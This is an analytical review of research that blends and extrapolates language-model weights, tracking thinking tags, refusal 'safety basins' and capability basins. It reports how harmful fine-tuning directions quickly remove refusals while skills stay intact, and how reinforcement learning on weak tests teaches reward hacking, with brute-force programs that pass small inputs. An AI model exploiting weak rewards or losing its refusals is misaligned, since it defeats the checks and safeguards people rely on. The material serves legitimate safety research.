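| α | Responses with the closing tag (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 15,097 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 16,794 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 12,448 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 11,189 |
| 0.6 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 12,681 |
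| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 17,574 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 22,813 |

The share of responses containing the tag rises from 10% to 90% somewhere between α = 0.4 and 0.6, so its transition width is below 0.2. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a width of 0.16, compared with 0.61 for mean accuracy.

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Up to α = 0.4, the blends improve but almost never produce the tag. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the tag spreads to every response, which they call "a critical and dramatic phase transition". Above 0.6, responses keep getting longer for little benefit. From α = 0.8 to 1, the model writes about 5,200 more tokens per problem without becoming more accurate.

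### What switched and what had already grown

The closing tag is a single token near the end of the reasoning, and a model can reason without it, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. The question asks whether the model considers itself smart and allows only three set phrases as answers. The Instruct model replies with one of the phrases. The blend at α = 0.4 starts with "Hmm", works through the three options in a long paragraph much like the Thinking model's, and settles on one. It then writes a tag that normally marks a call to an external tool, instead of the closing tag, and gives its answer. Wu and colleagues' measure so counts this response as having no explicit reasoning. At α = 0.8 the blend reasons in the same way and writes the correct tag.

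One example could be a fluke, but the averages on two other tests show the same pattern. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions, and IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check.

| α | GPQA: tag (%) | GPQA: accuracy (%) | GPQA: length | IFEval: tag (%) | IFEval: accuracy (%) | IFEval: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 570 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1,174 |
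| 0.2 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 1,107 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 61.3 | 5,634 | 1.6 | 70.2 | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 7,548 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 99.7 | 66.2 | 8,769 | 99.6 | 85.9 | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 8,427 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 1,556 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 65.8 | 9,114 | 100.0 | 86.6 | 2,091 |

On GPQA, most of the benefit of reasoning comes before the switch. At α = 0.4, responses are ten times as long as the Instruct model's and 82% of the total accuracy gain has occurred, but only 4% of responses contain the tag.

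On IFEval, accuracy falls by almost 15 points up to α = 0.5 and then jumps by 17 points in a single step of 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to prompts that limit the length of the answer. The closing tag probably explains the recovery. Evaluation software usually checks only the text after this tag. If Wu and colleagues' software did the same, a response with the wrong tag after its reasoning would fail a length limit, because the reasoning would count as part of the answer. The same response with the right tag would pass, so the jump would come from one token and a rule in the scoring software.

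The pattern on AIME is less clear. Response length rises slightly by α = 0.2, then falls to its lowest point in the middle of the switch. Accuracy rises faster during the switch, by 7.6 points per 0.1 of α, compared with 2.3 before it and 4.8 just after it. Sampling noise is about one point with 1,920 responses at each α, too little to explain these differences. But the share of problems solved at least once rises from 77% to 90% before the switch and stays at 90% throughout it. So between α = 0.4 and 0.6, the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

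### Where the switch falls

In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B the switch comes later, and its position depends on the test.

| α | AIME: tag (%) | IFEval: tag (%) | GPQA: tag (%) | GPQA: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 69.8 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.6 | 48.1 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 70.3 |
| 0.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 69.8 |
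| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.1 |

The tag appears in half of the 4B model's responses at about α = 0.47 or 0.48 on all three tests. The 30B model reaches that share at about 0.56 on GPQA, 0.57 on IFEval and just above 0.6 on AIME. A tester who used only AIME at α = 0.55 would conclude that the 30B model hardly ever switches modes, even though more than a third of its GPQA responses contain the tag.

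The GPQA results also separate the tag from the reasoning more clearly than the smaller model's results do. At α = 0.5, the blend scores 69.8%, slightly above the Thinking model, and writes 88% as many tokens. Only 1.5% of its responses contain the tag, so the full accuracy gain occurs before the tag becomes common.

Wu and colleagues repeated the sweep with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model with the same architecture and size. The tag appeared again, over a wider range of α, from 0.4 to 0.8.

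### Testing the "phase transition"

A constant rise in the tag's log-odds as α increases would be enough to produce such a steep curve. The IFEval figures fit this well. At α = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 the tag's log-odds are −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, which are rises of 5.0 and 4.7. On GPQA the two rises are 3.9 and 5.1. On AIME they are 4.6 and more than 7, so the log-odds may accelerate somewhat there.

This check is rough because each test has only three points, and each point averages over prompts that may switch at different values of α. Wu and colleagues also sampled from the blends at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which make up the last 5% of probability. Both settings sharpen a transition. If every prompt switched at the same α, sampling at a temperature of 1 would widen the AIME transition from 0.16 to about 0.27.

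"Phase transition" fairly describes the tag's appearance in the output. But the term also suggests that the model's reasoning is reorganised, and the lengths and GPQA scores are evidence against that.

### Which parts of the network matter

To find out where the mode is stored, Wu and colleagues blended only some of the 4B model's 36 layers at α = 0.8 and kept the Instruct model's weights in the rest. They tested the resulting models on AIME.

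| Layers blended | Responses with the tag (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 46.6 |
| First third | 0.0 | 42.5 |
| Middle third | 10.6 | 54.7 |
| Last third | 31.2 | 51.4 |
| First two-thirds | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| Last two-thirds | 100.0 | 69.5 |
| All | 99.95 | 80.5 |

They conclude that no single third can induce the thinking behaviour, but the last third alone puts the tag in 31.2% of responses. The third it is blended with gives 10.6% alone, and blending both gives 100%, far more than the sum of about 42%.

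Adding log-odds instead of percentages resolves most of the puzzle. The Instruct model produced no tags in 1,920 responses, so by the rule of three its log-odds of producing one are below about −6.5. Blending only the middle third of the layers raises the log-odds to −2.1, and blending only the last third raises them to −0.8. If the two increases add up, blending both thirds should produce the tag in at least 97% of responses. Each group of layers may raise the log-odds by a steady amount, and the tag becomes common once the total increase is large enough.

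Each layer also has an attention part, which lets each token draw on information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. When Wu and colleagues blended everything except the feed-forward networks, the tag's share fell from 99.95% to 0.68% and accuracy fell from 80.5% to 51.9%. When they left out the attention parts instead, the tag's share was 99.9% and accuracy fell to 71.5%.

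Wu and colleagues infer that the feed-forward parts make the model think in steps and the attention parts enable it to think correctly. The response lengths fit this poorly. Without the feed-forward changes, the model almost never wrote the tag, yet its responses averaged 70% of the Thinking model's length, compared with 59% without the attention changes. The experiment does show that the tag depends on the feed-forward parts, but these also hold most of the weights in a typical language model, so leaving out their changes removes most of the difference between the endpoints.

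### Choosing α for each question

Easy questions may not need the Thinking model's explicit reasoning, so Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, set α separately for each question, using the same Qwen3-4B pair. They justify this by claiming that interpolation changes reasoning smoothly, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues.

They recorded the model's activations at the thinking tag for 50 mathematics problems and found the direction in which these varied most as α changed. Position along that direction had a correlation of 0.974 with α, well above the 0.87 that a perfect step in the middle would give. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests also changed gradually, from 78.4% at α = 0 to 81.0% at 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5, 89.9% at 0.7 and 88.2% at 1.

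Their results for the thinking tag nevertheless agree with Wu and colleagues'. On all five tests, no responses used the tag at α = 0.3 and at least 98% did at 0.7. The activations can therefore change steadily while the output switches.

Yang and colleagues also offer proofs of smoothness, but these do little to settle the question. One shows that a change in α moves the activations by at most a constant times that change. That constant is a product of factors from every layer and could be very large, so the theorem permits very steep changes. Another proves that accuracy never falls as α grows, but it rules out an abrupt rise by assumption. It assumes that departures from a straight line change slowly enough that the accuracy curve is never more than twice as steep as the line. Measured accuracy also fell slightly between α = 0.7 and α = 1, contrary to the proof's conclusion.

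The sweep is most informative when split by difficulty, so the table lists the five tests from easiest to hardest. It also adds a second pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it.

| Test | 4B pair, α = 0.5: tag (%) | 7B pair, α = 0.5: tag (%) | 7B pair, α = 0.7: tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 83 | 71 | 99 |
| MATH-500 | 72 | 13 | 95 |
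| AMC 2023 | 61 | 8 | 92 |
| AIME 2024 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| AIME 2025 | 54 | 0 | 60 |

Models generally switch later on harder problems. With the 7B pair, the switch is mostly complete at α = 0.5 on school arithmetic but has not begun on AIME. Averaging across tests would make the change look much more gradual than it is on any one test.

Results from the 7B pair also suggest that response length is a poor measure of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, the blend at α = 0.5 wrote about 15,300 tokens per response, ten times as many as the direct model, but it never wrote the tag and solved the same 20% of problems. Accuracy improved as the tag appeared, reaching 36.7% at α = 0.7, where half the responses contained it. The longer responses at α = 0.5 may not have helped because the blend could not finish its reasoning, and a response without an answer scores zero.

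The method for choosing α without training uses the confidence of the two endpoints when they answer at once. If these confidences are c₀ and c₁, the method computes

S = 1 − (c₀ + c₁)/2 + |c₀ − c₁|

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 0.3)/0.3))

S is large when the models are unsure or when their confidence differs. If both confidences are 0.95, S is 0.05 and α is 0.30. If they are 0.5 and 0.9, S is 0.7 and α is 0.79. If the model switches modes near α = 0.5, it answers directly in the first case and reasons explicitly in the second, so the formula partly selects between two modes. The tag appeared in 41% of responses on GSM8K and 94% on the 2025 AIME problems.

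This method scored 90.7% on average with 40% fewer tokens than the Thinking model. A version that learns to choose α from examples scored 91.6% with 29% fewer. The best fixed blend, at α = 0.7, scored 89.9% with 27% fewer, so choosing α per question added about one or two points.

### The same order in a reinforcement learning update

The Qwen blends do not show what happens between a model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from such a pair, though mostly by extrapolation. It uses Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model that reasons explicitly or answers directly depending on a few tokens in the prompt. In direct mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block with its closing tag, so the model does not need to write another. The original model never wrote another in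 1,260 responses.

The model was trained in direct mode, with rewards only for correct answers to mathematics problems, and the resulting weight change was then scaled. The table shows results in direct mode on 90 AIME problems. Reflection words are terms such as "wait" and "alternatively".

| α | Reflection words per response | Mean length (tokens) | Responses with the closing tag (%) | Accuracy (%) |
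|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2,700 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 7,700 | 0 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 29.7 | 10,500 | 6 | 57 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 14,200 | 19 | 69 |
| 3 | 120.5 | 19,200 | 51 | 72 |
| 5 | 464.5 | 28,400 | 41 | 42 |

Reasoning again grew well before the tag appeared. At α = 1, responses were almost three times as long as the original model's and had twelve times as many reflection words, but none contained the tag. The share of responses with the tag then rose slowly, to 6% at α = 1.5 and 51% at α = 3. It never exceeded 54%, partly because more and more responses reached the 32,768-token limit before they finished.

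When the tag did appear, it came about 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes in the model's explicit reasoning mode. Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the 74% the original model scores in that mode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training largely reactivated a way of reasoning the model already had. Their experiment on activations supports this. During generation, they replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's along the eight directions in each layer that best separate the two modes. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain, while doing the same with eight random directions removed none.

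A behaviour that appears along a path may therefore be new only for the prompt used in testing. In this case, a different prompt would have produced explicit reasoning at α = 0.

Zhu and colleagues also compared two stages of the same training run. Multiplying the weight change from the first 15 steps by 7 gave a tag share of 19% and an accuracy of 68%, while multiplying the change from the first 67 steps by 2 gave 19% and 69%. The first model had moved almost twice as far in weight space as the second (3.6 units compared with 1.9), but the activations in both had shifted about equally far towards the reasoning mode. The researchers note that two points can't establish a rule, but in this pair the activations predicted the mode much better than distance in weight space did.

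### Refusal between a base model and a chat model

The first few tokens of a response also usually determine whether a model refuses. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) blended the weights of the pretrained Llama-2-7B with those of Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They gave each blend 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted how many it did not refuse.

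The chat model (α = 1) refused far more often than the pretrained one, and blends with α slightly below 1 refused as reliably as the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because a small amount of harmful fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, which had suggested that small changes to the chat model's weights would sharply reduce how often it refused.

The log-odds of refusing may still change steadily along the flat stretch. Peng and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely token, so their curve counts only how many of the 80 requests have switched at each α.

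The scoring method also affects the curve. Peng and colleagues detected refusals with a program that searched each response for stock refusal phrases. When they used the chat model's prompt format, the pretrained model often repeated the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. The program counted these repetitions as refusals, so the pretrained model looked safer than it was.

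Such errors can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. Suppose the pretrained model never refuses but repeats the instructions 30% of the time, and this repetition stops by α = 0.3, before real refusals begin. The measured refusal rate would fall from 30% to zero and then climb to 100%, although the true rate never fell. Nonsense causes the opposite error because it contains no refusal phrase. Measuring refusals across values of α therefore requires a second scorer and a check for collapse.

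### Why a random direction is not an interpolation path

In a different experiment, which produced the paper's best-known result, Peng and colleagues added random numbers to the weights of four chat models, scaled to the size of each layer's own weights. Small changes left refusals intact, but beyond a certain size, refusals vanished in a drop that the paper compares to a step function. Peng and colleagues named the region where refusals stay intact the "safety basin".

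The shape remained when Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, replaced the phrase search, and when the test used a second set of harmful requests, so it was probably not a scoring error. It was also not simply collapse, because Llama-2-7B-chat still wrote fluently over part of the range where it had stopped refusing and lost its fluency only after larger changes.

The drop along a random direction shows how much arbitrary damage to the weights a behaviour can withstand. It does not show what happens between a base model and a chat model, because interpolation gradually replaces one set of trained weights with another, and a random direction has no second trained model at its far end.

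A random direction is also almost perpendicular to the path from base to chat. For a network with n weights, the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is about √(2/(πn)). With 7 billion weights this is roughly 0.00001, so a random step makes almost no progress along that path.

The two studies also cover different distances. Peng and colleagues made random changes up to half the size of each layer's weights. The two Qwen3-4B models that Yang and colleagues blended have weights with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, so if those weights are equal in size, the models are less than 15% of that size apart. A drop that occurs at 30% in a random direction would be well beyond that distance.

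Direct comparisons confirm that direction matters. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved a chat model's weights along the difference between it and its unaligned counterpart, and also along directions produced by harmful fine-tuning. The model stayed safe over a far wider range along the first direction. The same was true of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and the researchers describe the safe region as a narrow corridor. This region must end before it reaches the unaligned model, which lies on the same line and does not refuse reliably.

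The prompt also moves the edge. Peng and colleagues scored each model by its average safety over the range of random changes. Llama-3-8B-instruct scored 81 out of 100 with no system prompt and 90 with the safety instructions written for Llama-2. A sweep with one prompt therefore measures the edge for that prompt only. Example answers similarly shifted the crossing point in the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues.

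### Whether abilities have sharp edges too

Peng and colleagues thought that the basin was specific to safety. When they changed Llama-2-7B-chat's weights at random, its scores on multiple-choice questions about algebra, history and foreign policy declined gradually. The algebra and foreign policy scores also had a peak away from the original model, which suggests that the curves are quite noisy.

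Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at exactly 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge under small random changes to the weights, but larger changes destroyed both abilities.

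Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement to how answers were scored. They say the earlier capability scores used the probabilities the model gives to predetermined answers, which change continuously. In their own tests, they had the model write out its answers and marked each one right or wrong. When they scored with probabilities instead, the curves became smooth. The same effect made some emergent abilities look sudden.

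Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a product of right-or-wrong marking. Within it, the model often phrased its solution differently and still reached the correct answer, even when it always picked the most likely token, so its route to the answer tolerates some variation. This argument is reasonable for the flat region but applies less to the edge, where many answers could still become wrong one after another as their margins shrink.

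The edges are not equally sharp either. For coding, Chen and colleagues give the score at each size of random change:

| Size of change (thousandths) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score (%) | 88 | 89 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 54 | 45 | 11 | 0 |

The middle 80% of the drop in score happens between about 3.1 and 5.6. That range covers almost half of the distance from the original model to the point where 90% of the score is gone, so the decline is gradual but steeper towards the end. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a smooth curve and no clear basin, and larger models had wider and more distinct basins. Peng and colleagues likewise found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one.

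Using a statistical test, Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions preserve safety completely up to a certain distance. Such a claim needs only 44 randomly chosen directions that all pass, because if 90% or fewer of directions were safe, the chance of all 44 passing would be at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. But the remaining directions could include every one that training would take, and they did find directions in which a very short step ruins all abilities at once.

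They therefore also examined three directions in which fine-tuning had moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The first led to an official further-trained version of the model, and safety along it behaved much as it did in random directions, with a flat region and a steep edge. The second came from fine-tuning on general instructions that differed from the model's earlier training data, and its flat region was narrower. The third came from training on harmful examples, and refusals disappeared within a short distance while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

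In the third result, the model changes mode without collapsing. Chen and colleagues link this change to the opening tokens of the response, where the model had learned to start by agreeing. The experiment stretched all three directions to the same length as the random ones, so the curves may extend well past the fine-tuned models. The curves show that the position of the edge depends on the direction, but not where the switch occurs between α = 0 and 1.

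## Behaviour taught by reinforcement learning: programs that exploit weak tests

A refusal or a thinking tag shows up in a few tokens. Reinforcement learning can also teach habits that show only in the finished work, such as doing just enough to pass the tests. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, produced this habit on purpose and followed it between and beyond two reinforcement-trained models. (They are a different group from the one that introduced ExPO.)

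### Six rewards, from loose to strict

Competitive programming problems require a program that gives the right answer within time and memory limits. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, may be fast enough on small inputs but too slow on large ones. If training tests programs only on small inputs, such a program still earns full reward. This is a mild case of reward exploitation, or "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

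Zheng and colleagues defined a family of rewards for a program y:

R_k(y) = 1 if y passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

They used k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, plus a version that includes every test. Any program that earns a stricter reward also earns all the looser ones. They trained a separate model under each reward from the same starting checkpoint, with the same problems and training settings and no penalty for moving away from that checkpoint.

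They repeated this in three settings. In pure reasoning, the model reasons and then writes one program. In tool use, it can run Python code up to six times before submitting. In agentic coding, it works in a terminal with its own files for up to 72 turns. They used a 32-billion-parameter model in all three settings and a 7-billion-parameter model only in pure reasoning.

Every model then faced the full tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The tests ran from the smallest input to the largest and stopped at the first failure, which gave each attempt one of four labels:

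- correct, if the program passed every test
- resource-limit failure, if it ran out of time or memory
- correctness failure, if it gave a wrong answer or crashed
- format error, if the response contained no readable program

### Slow programs give way to wrong ones

Stricter tests did not raise the solve rate. In pure reasoning, Zheng and colleagues repeated some of the 32B runs with three random seeds. Over the whole benchmark, models trained with k = 3 solved 61.7% and models trained on every test solved 61.6%. On hard problems, the k = 3 models hit a resource limit in 17.3% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for models trained on every test, but gave fewer wrong answers (37.5% compared with 49.0%).

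The exchange also happens within single problems. Some 43.7% of the resource-limit failures under the loosest reward became correctness failures under the strictest. The exchange occurs only on problems near the limit of a model's ability. The 32B model shows it on hard problems, and the 7B model already shows it on medium ones.

The researchers then blended a loosely trained model (α = 0) with a strictly trained one (α = 1). As α rises, resource-limit failures fall and correctness failures rise smoothly, while the solve rate stays almost level. These trends continue past both endpoints. In the tool-use setting, the solve rate is nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range it drops because format errors rise sharply, mostly from models that run out of tokens before submitting a program. The trends continue most cleanly in agentic coding. In pure reasoning, the results are more scattered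 and the trends break down earlier. The 7B model has the narrowest stable range.

The behaviour keeps changing beyond both endpoints, so the range between them does not contain a complete switch. The endpoints are also fairly similar. A fall from 17.3% to 8.7% is a change of only 0.8 in log-odds, too small to produce a visible S-curve. The result is good evidence that blending can change a habit learned from reward gradually, but weak evidence about habits that one endpoint nearly always shows and the other almost never does.

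Blending the rewards instead of the weights gave a similar result. Zheng and colleagues averaged the six rewards by training a model with a sixth of a point for each of the six thresholds it passed. The resulting model was on the existing trade-off curve.

The weight changes are spread almost evenly over the network's 64 layers, but swapping only the middle 32 between the two endpoints reproduced the whole shift in behaviour. Eight layers near the centre accounted for about half of the shift.

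### Whether "slow" means correct but slow

A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug that no test ran long enough to expose. To check this, Zheng and colleagues reran the resource-limit failures of their trained models with a time limit 100 times as long. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test. For those that still failed without giving a wrong answer, a language model judged whether the method was sound, and the researchers reviewed disagreements by hand. In total, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures were correctness failures.

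The trade-off remained after relabelling and grew slightly. In the tool-use setting before relabelling, resource-limit failures fell 36%, from 140 under the loosest reward to 89 under the strictest. After relabelling, the drop was 48%, from about 133 to 69.

The description "correct but slow" is less well supported. In the same setting, the number of programs that passed every test when given more time was about 31 under the loosest reward and 32 under the strictest. The decline came mostly from programs that were still running after 100 times the limit, and only the judge's opinion supports calling those correct. In the other two settings, the number of confirmed programs did fall, from about 57 to 36 in pure reasoning and from 37 to 19 in agentic coding. The check also covered only trained checkpoints, so the labels for blended and extrapolated models rest on the assumption that those models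 fail in the same ways.

Running times test extrapolation more directly. Zheng and colleagues compared the strict model with the extrapolated one at α = 2 on 141 medium and hard problems that both had solved. Programs from the extrapolated model ran 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.27. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. This figure is probably inflated, because selecting the strict model's slowest programs also selects programs that were slow by chance. A language model attributed 48% of the noticeable speedups to a better algorithm or data structure.

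To remedy reward exploitation, they propose training one model on a deliberately weak reward, finding the direction in which its weights differ from those of a strictly trained model, and moving the strict model's weights the opposite way. In their experiments, this suppresses slow programs, but on hard problems the model gives wrong answers instead.

### Which problems get solved

The average solve rate stays flat across α because gains on some problems roughly cancel losses on others. The models had ten attempts per problem at each α, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Of the 123 hard problems, the models solved 24.4% at every α, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% (58 problems) at only some values of α.

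Much of that 47.2% could be due to chance. If a model's probability ρ of solving a problem in one attempt is the same at every α, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts at each α is q = 1 − (1 − ρ)¹⁰. In a sweep with 11 values of α, the probability that the problem will seem to be solved at some values but not others is 1 − q¹¹ − (1 − q)¹¹.

| Constant success rate per attempt | Solved at least once in 10 attempts | Seems to change along the axis |
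|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 40% | more than 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 71% |
| 30% | 97% | 27% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

So any problem that a model solves between about 1% and 20% of the time will probably fall in the middle group, even if α has no effect on it. Many hard problems are likely to be in this range.

Chance can't explain everything, though. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of problems solved at two values of α, defined as the number solved at both divided by the number solved at either. The overlap is more than 80% for neighbouring values and falls steadily to about 55% at the extremes, whereas pure noise would give the same overlap at every distance. Format errors must cause some of the fall at the extremes, because they shrink the solved sets, but the overlap also falls with distance when both values lie between the endpoints,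 where the solve rate is flat.

Pooling gives further evidence that success rates depend on α. If they did not, dividing a fixed number of attempts among five models would gain nothing over giving them all to one. With 250 attempts per problem, the best pool of five, which included extrapolated models, solved 3.3% more than the best single model. The researchers chose that pool using the same problems, which inflates its result. But pools chosen this way also helped on a newer set of hard problems, given enough attempts and submissions.

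A second experiment interpolated between two 7B models, one trained to succeed on a single attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight, with 200 attempts per problem. Of 203 hard problems, 38 were solved at every α, 94 at none and 71 at only some. The larger sample doesn't remove the noise, because one success in 200 still counts as solving the problem. It lowers the success rates at which chance decides whether a problem counts as solved by a factor of about 20. Comparing success rates, with a repeated sample at one α to measure chance variation, would separate real changes in which problems are solved from noise much better than counting solved problems.

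### What the models do when a method fails

Two transcripts from the tool-use setting illustrate the change. In the first problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid and the program must report where each one lands. Both endpoint models began with an efficient method that processes the bars in reverse order, and both got the sample answer wrong. The loosely trained model eventually switched to simulating the fall step by step, which passed all the tests. The strictly trained model used all six tool calls on variants of the efficient method and submitted a program whose output it had identified as wrong.

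The loose model solved this problem in all five attempts and the strict model in none. Even if both models had a 50% chance of solving each of the 123 hard problems on any attempt, we would expect a split this complete on only about 0.24 of them by luck, so this difference is probably real.

The second problem is to find the largest palindrome with a given number of digits that is divisible by a given number. Both models started with brute force and found that it timed out on large inputs. The strict model switched to dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller subproblems, and succeeded. The loose model submitted the slow program. According to the paper's commentary, it had used up its tool calls, but the transcript shows that three of the six were unused. Over five attempts, the strict model succeeded once and the loose model never did, which is no evidence of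 a difference in ability.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each model more readily abandons a failing method when the alternative is one its training reward favoured. This comes close to goal-directed behaviour, in which a system keeps pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. However, two transcripts can only suggest this pattern, and the study doesn't count how often models change method at each α.

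The larger limitation is that the sweep can't show how an agent's cycle of acting and revising would first appear, because the model at α = 0 already has it. Both endpoints were trained by reinforcement learning and differ only in how strict the reward was. In the tool-use setting, they started from a shared checkpoint that was already an agent of sorts. The researchers had first used reinforcement learning to teach tool calls and speed tests, then trained that checkpoint on successful transcripts from those runs. So both endpoints, and presumably the blends between them, write code, run it, read the result and revise. The sweep does show that the standard an agent works to can change gradually.

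### Merging reinforcement-trained and supervised models

If reinforcement learning changes weights differently from supervised training, smooth curves found with one may not carry over to the other. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on five tasks in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each task with both methods, merged the models in pairs, and measured how much of each skill the merged models kept. The table shows results for plain averaging (α = 0.5).

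| Task | Supervised: before and after merging | Reinforcement-trained: before and after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9, 52.0 | 64.6, 62.1 |
| Code | 60.5, 56.0 | 65.6, 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 63.9, 49.2 | 90.0, 84.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2, 30.8 | 85.2, 37.8 |
| Ranking | 52.8, 51.6 | 55.7, 54.4 |

Across the five tasks, the supervised models lost 26% of their average score and the reinforcement-trained ones lost 17%. (The paper gives 22% for the supervised models, but its starting average of 61.5 doesn't match the five scores, which average 65.1.) The gap was wider with TIES, a merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging. With TIES, the supervised models lost 23% and the reinforcement-trained ones lost 7%.

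The distance the weights moved explains part of this. On mathematics, supervised training moved them 6.50 units and reinforcement learning only 0.78. The bound from Zhou and colleagues grows with the square of the distance, so it allows about 70 times as much curvature on the longer path. Supervised training on the model's own answers moved the weights 2.36 units, so the source of the data seems to matter. Ren and colleagues add that reinforcement learning scales each update by how much better or worse an answer did than expected, and that this difference shrinks as the model comes to succeed every time. Ren and colleagues also used a learning rate five times higher for supervised training, which would by itself lengthen the path.

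The comparison is also weaker because Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following before reinforcement learning. A merged model could therefore keep much of its skill in those three tasks even if merging erased everything that reinforcement learning had added. The fine-tuning did not include logic puzzles, and on these the reinforcement-trained models lost more than half of their score when merged. A single blend at α = 0.5 can't show whether that loss was gradual.

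In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about plain averaging. They merged three agents, for coding, tool use and long-context memory, that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Training had noticeably changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% for the tool agent and 54.3% for the memory agent. When only one agent has changed a weight, averaging the three models leaves a third of that change.

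Yuan and colleagues took only the weights that a single agent had changed and cut those changes to a third of their size. The agent's performance on its own tasks dropped sharply. For those weights, this amounts to testing α = 1/3 between a general model and a reinforcement-trained agent. Much of the skill is missing at that point, but the test doesn't show whether it returns steadily or all at once. Keeping such changes at full strength worked better. On one tool-use test, the original model scored 55% and the tool agent 89%. A merge that simply combined the weight differences scored 69.5%, and the version with full-strength changes scored 91.5%.

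### Blends of tool-using agents

Combining skills in one agent often lowers its performance. In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for planning, searching and writing in a research agent. Fixed merges of the three averaged about 35% over eight benchmarks, compared with 45.5% when the agent loaded one adapter at a time.

In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep that showed something closer to a sudden loss of agency. (This is not the group that studied linear training dynamics.) They combined a coding agent with a mathematical reasoning model of the same architecture and tested the result on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Alone, the agent resolved 44.0% of the issues, taking about 175 steps per issue and using 253 tokens of reasoning per step. The reasoning model resolved 0.2%, taking 9 steps per issue and using 1,801 tokens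 of reasoning per step.

Simply adding the reasoning model's weight change to the agent raised its success rate to 47.6% and halved its steps to 87 at the best setting. The agent behaved much as before when less of the change was added, but when more was added, its reasoning length jumped to near the 81,920-token limit for one response and it stopped acting on its environment. Blending along an arc between the two models produced the same pattern.

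This looks abrupt, but a blend that runs to the limit is doing something neither endpoint normally does, rather than switching from one endpoint's behaviour to the other's. The reasoning model itself stops after about 1,800 tokens on average. The blend seems to be failing to stop, and a small drop in the probability of the token that ends the reasoning can make this failure increase very quickly.

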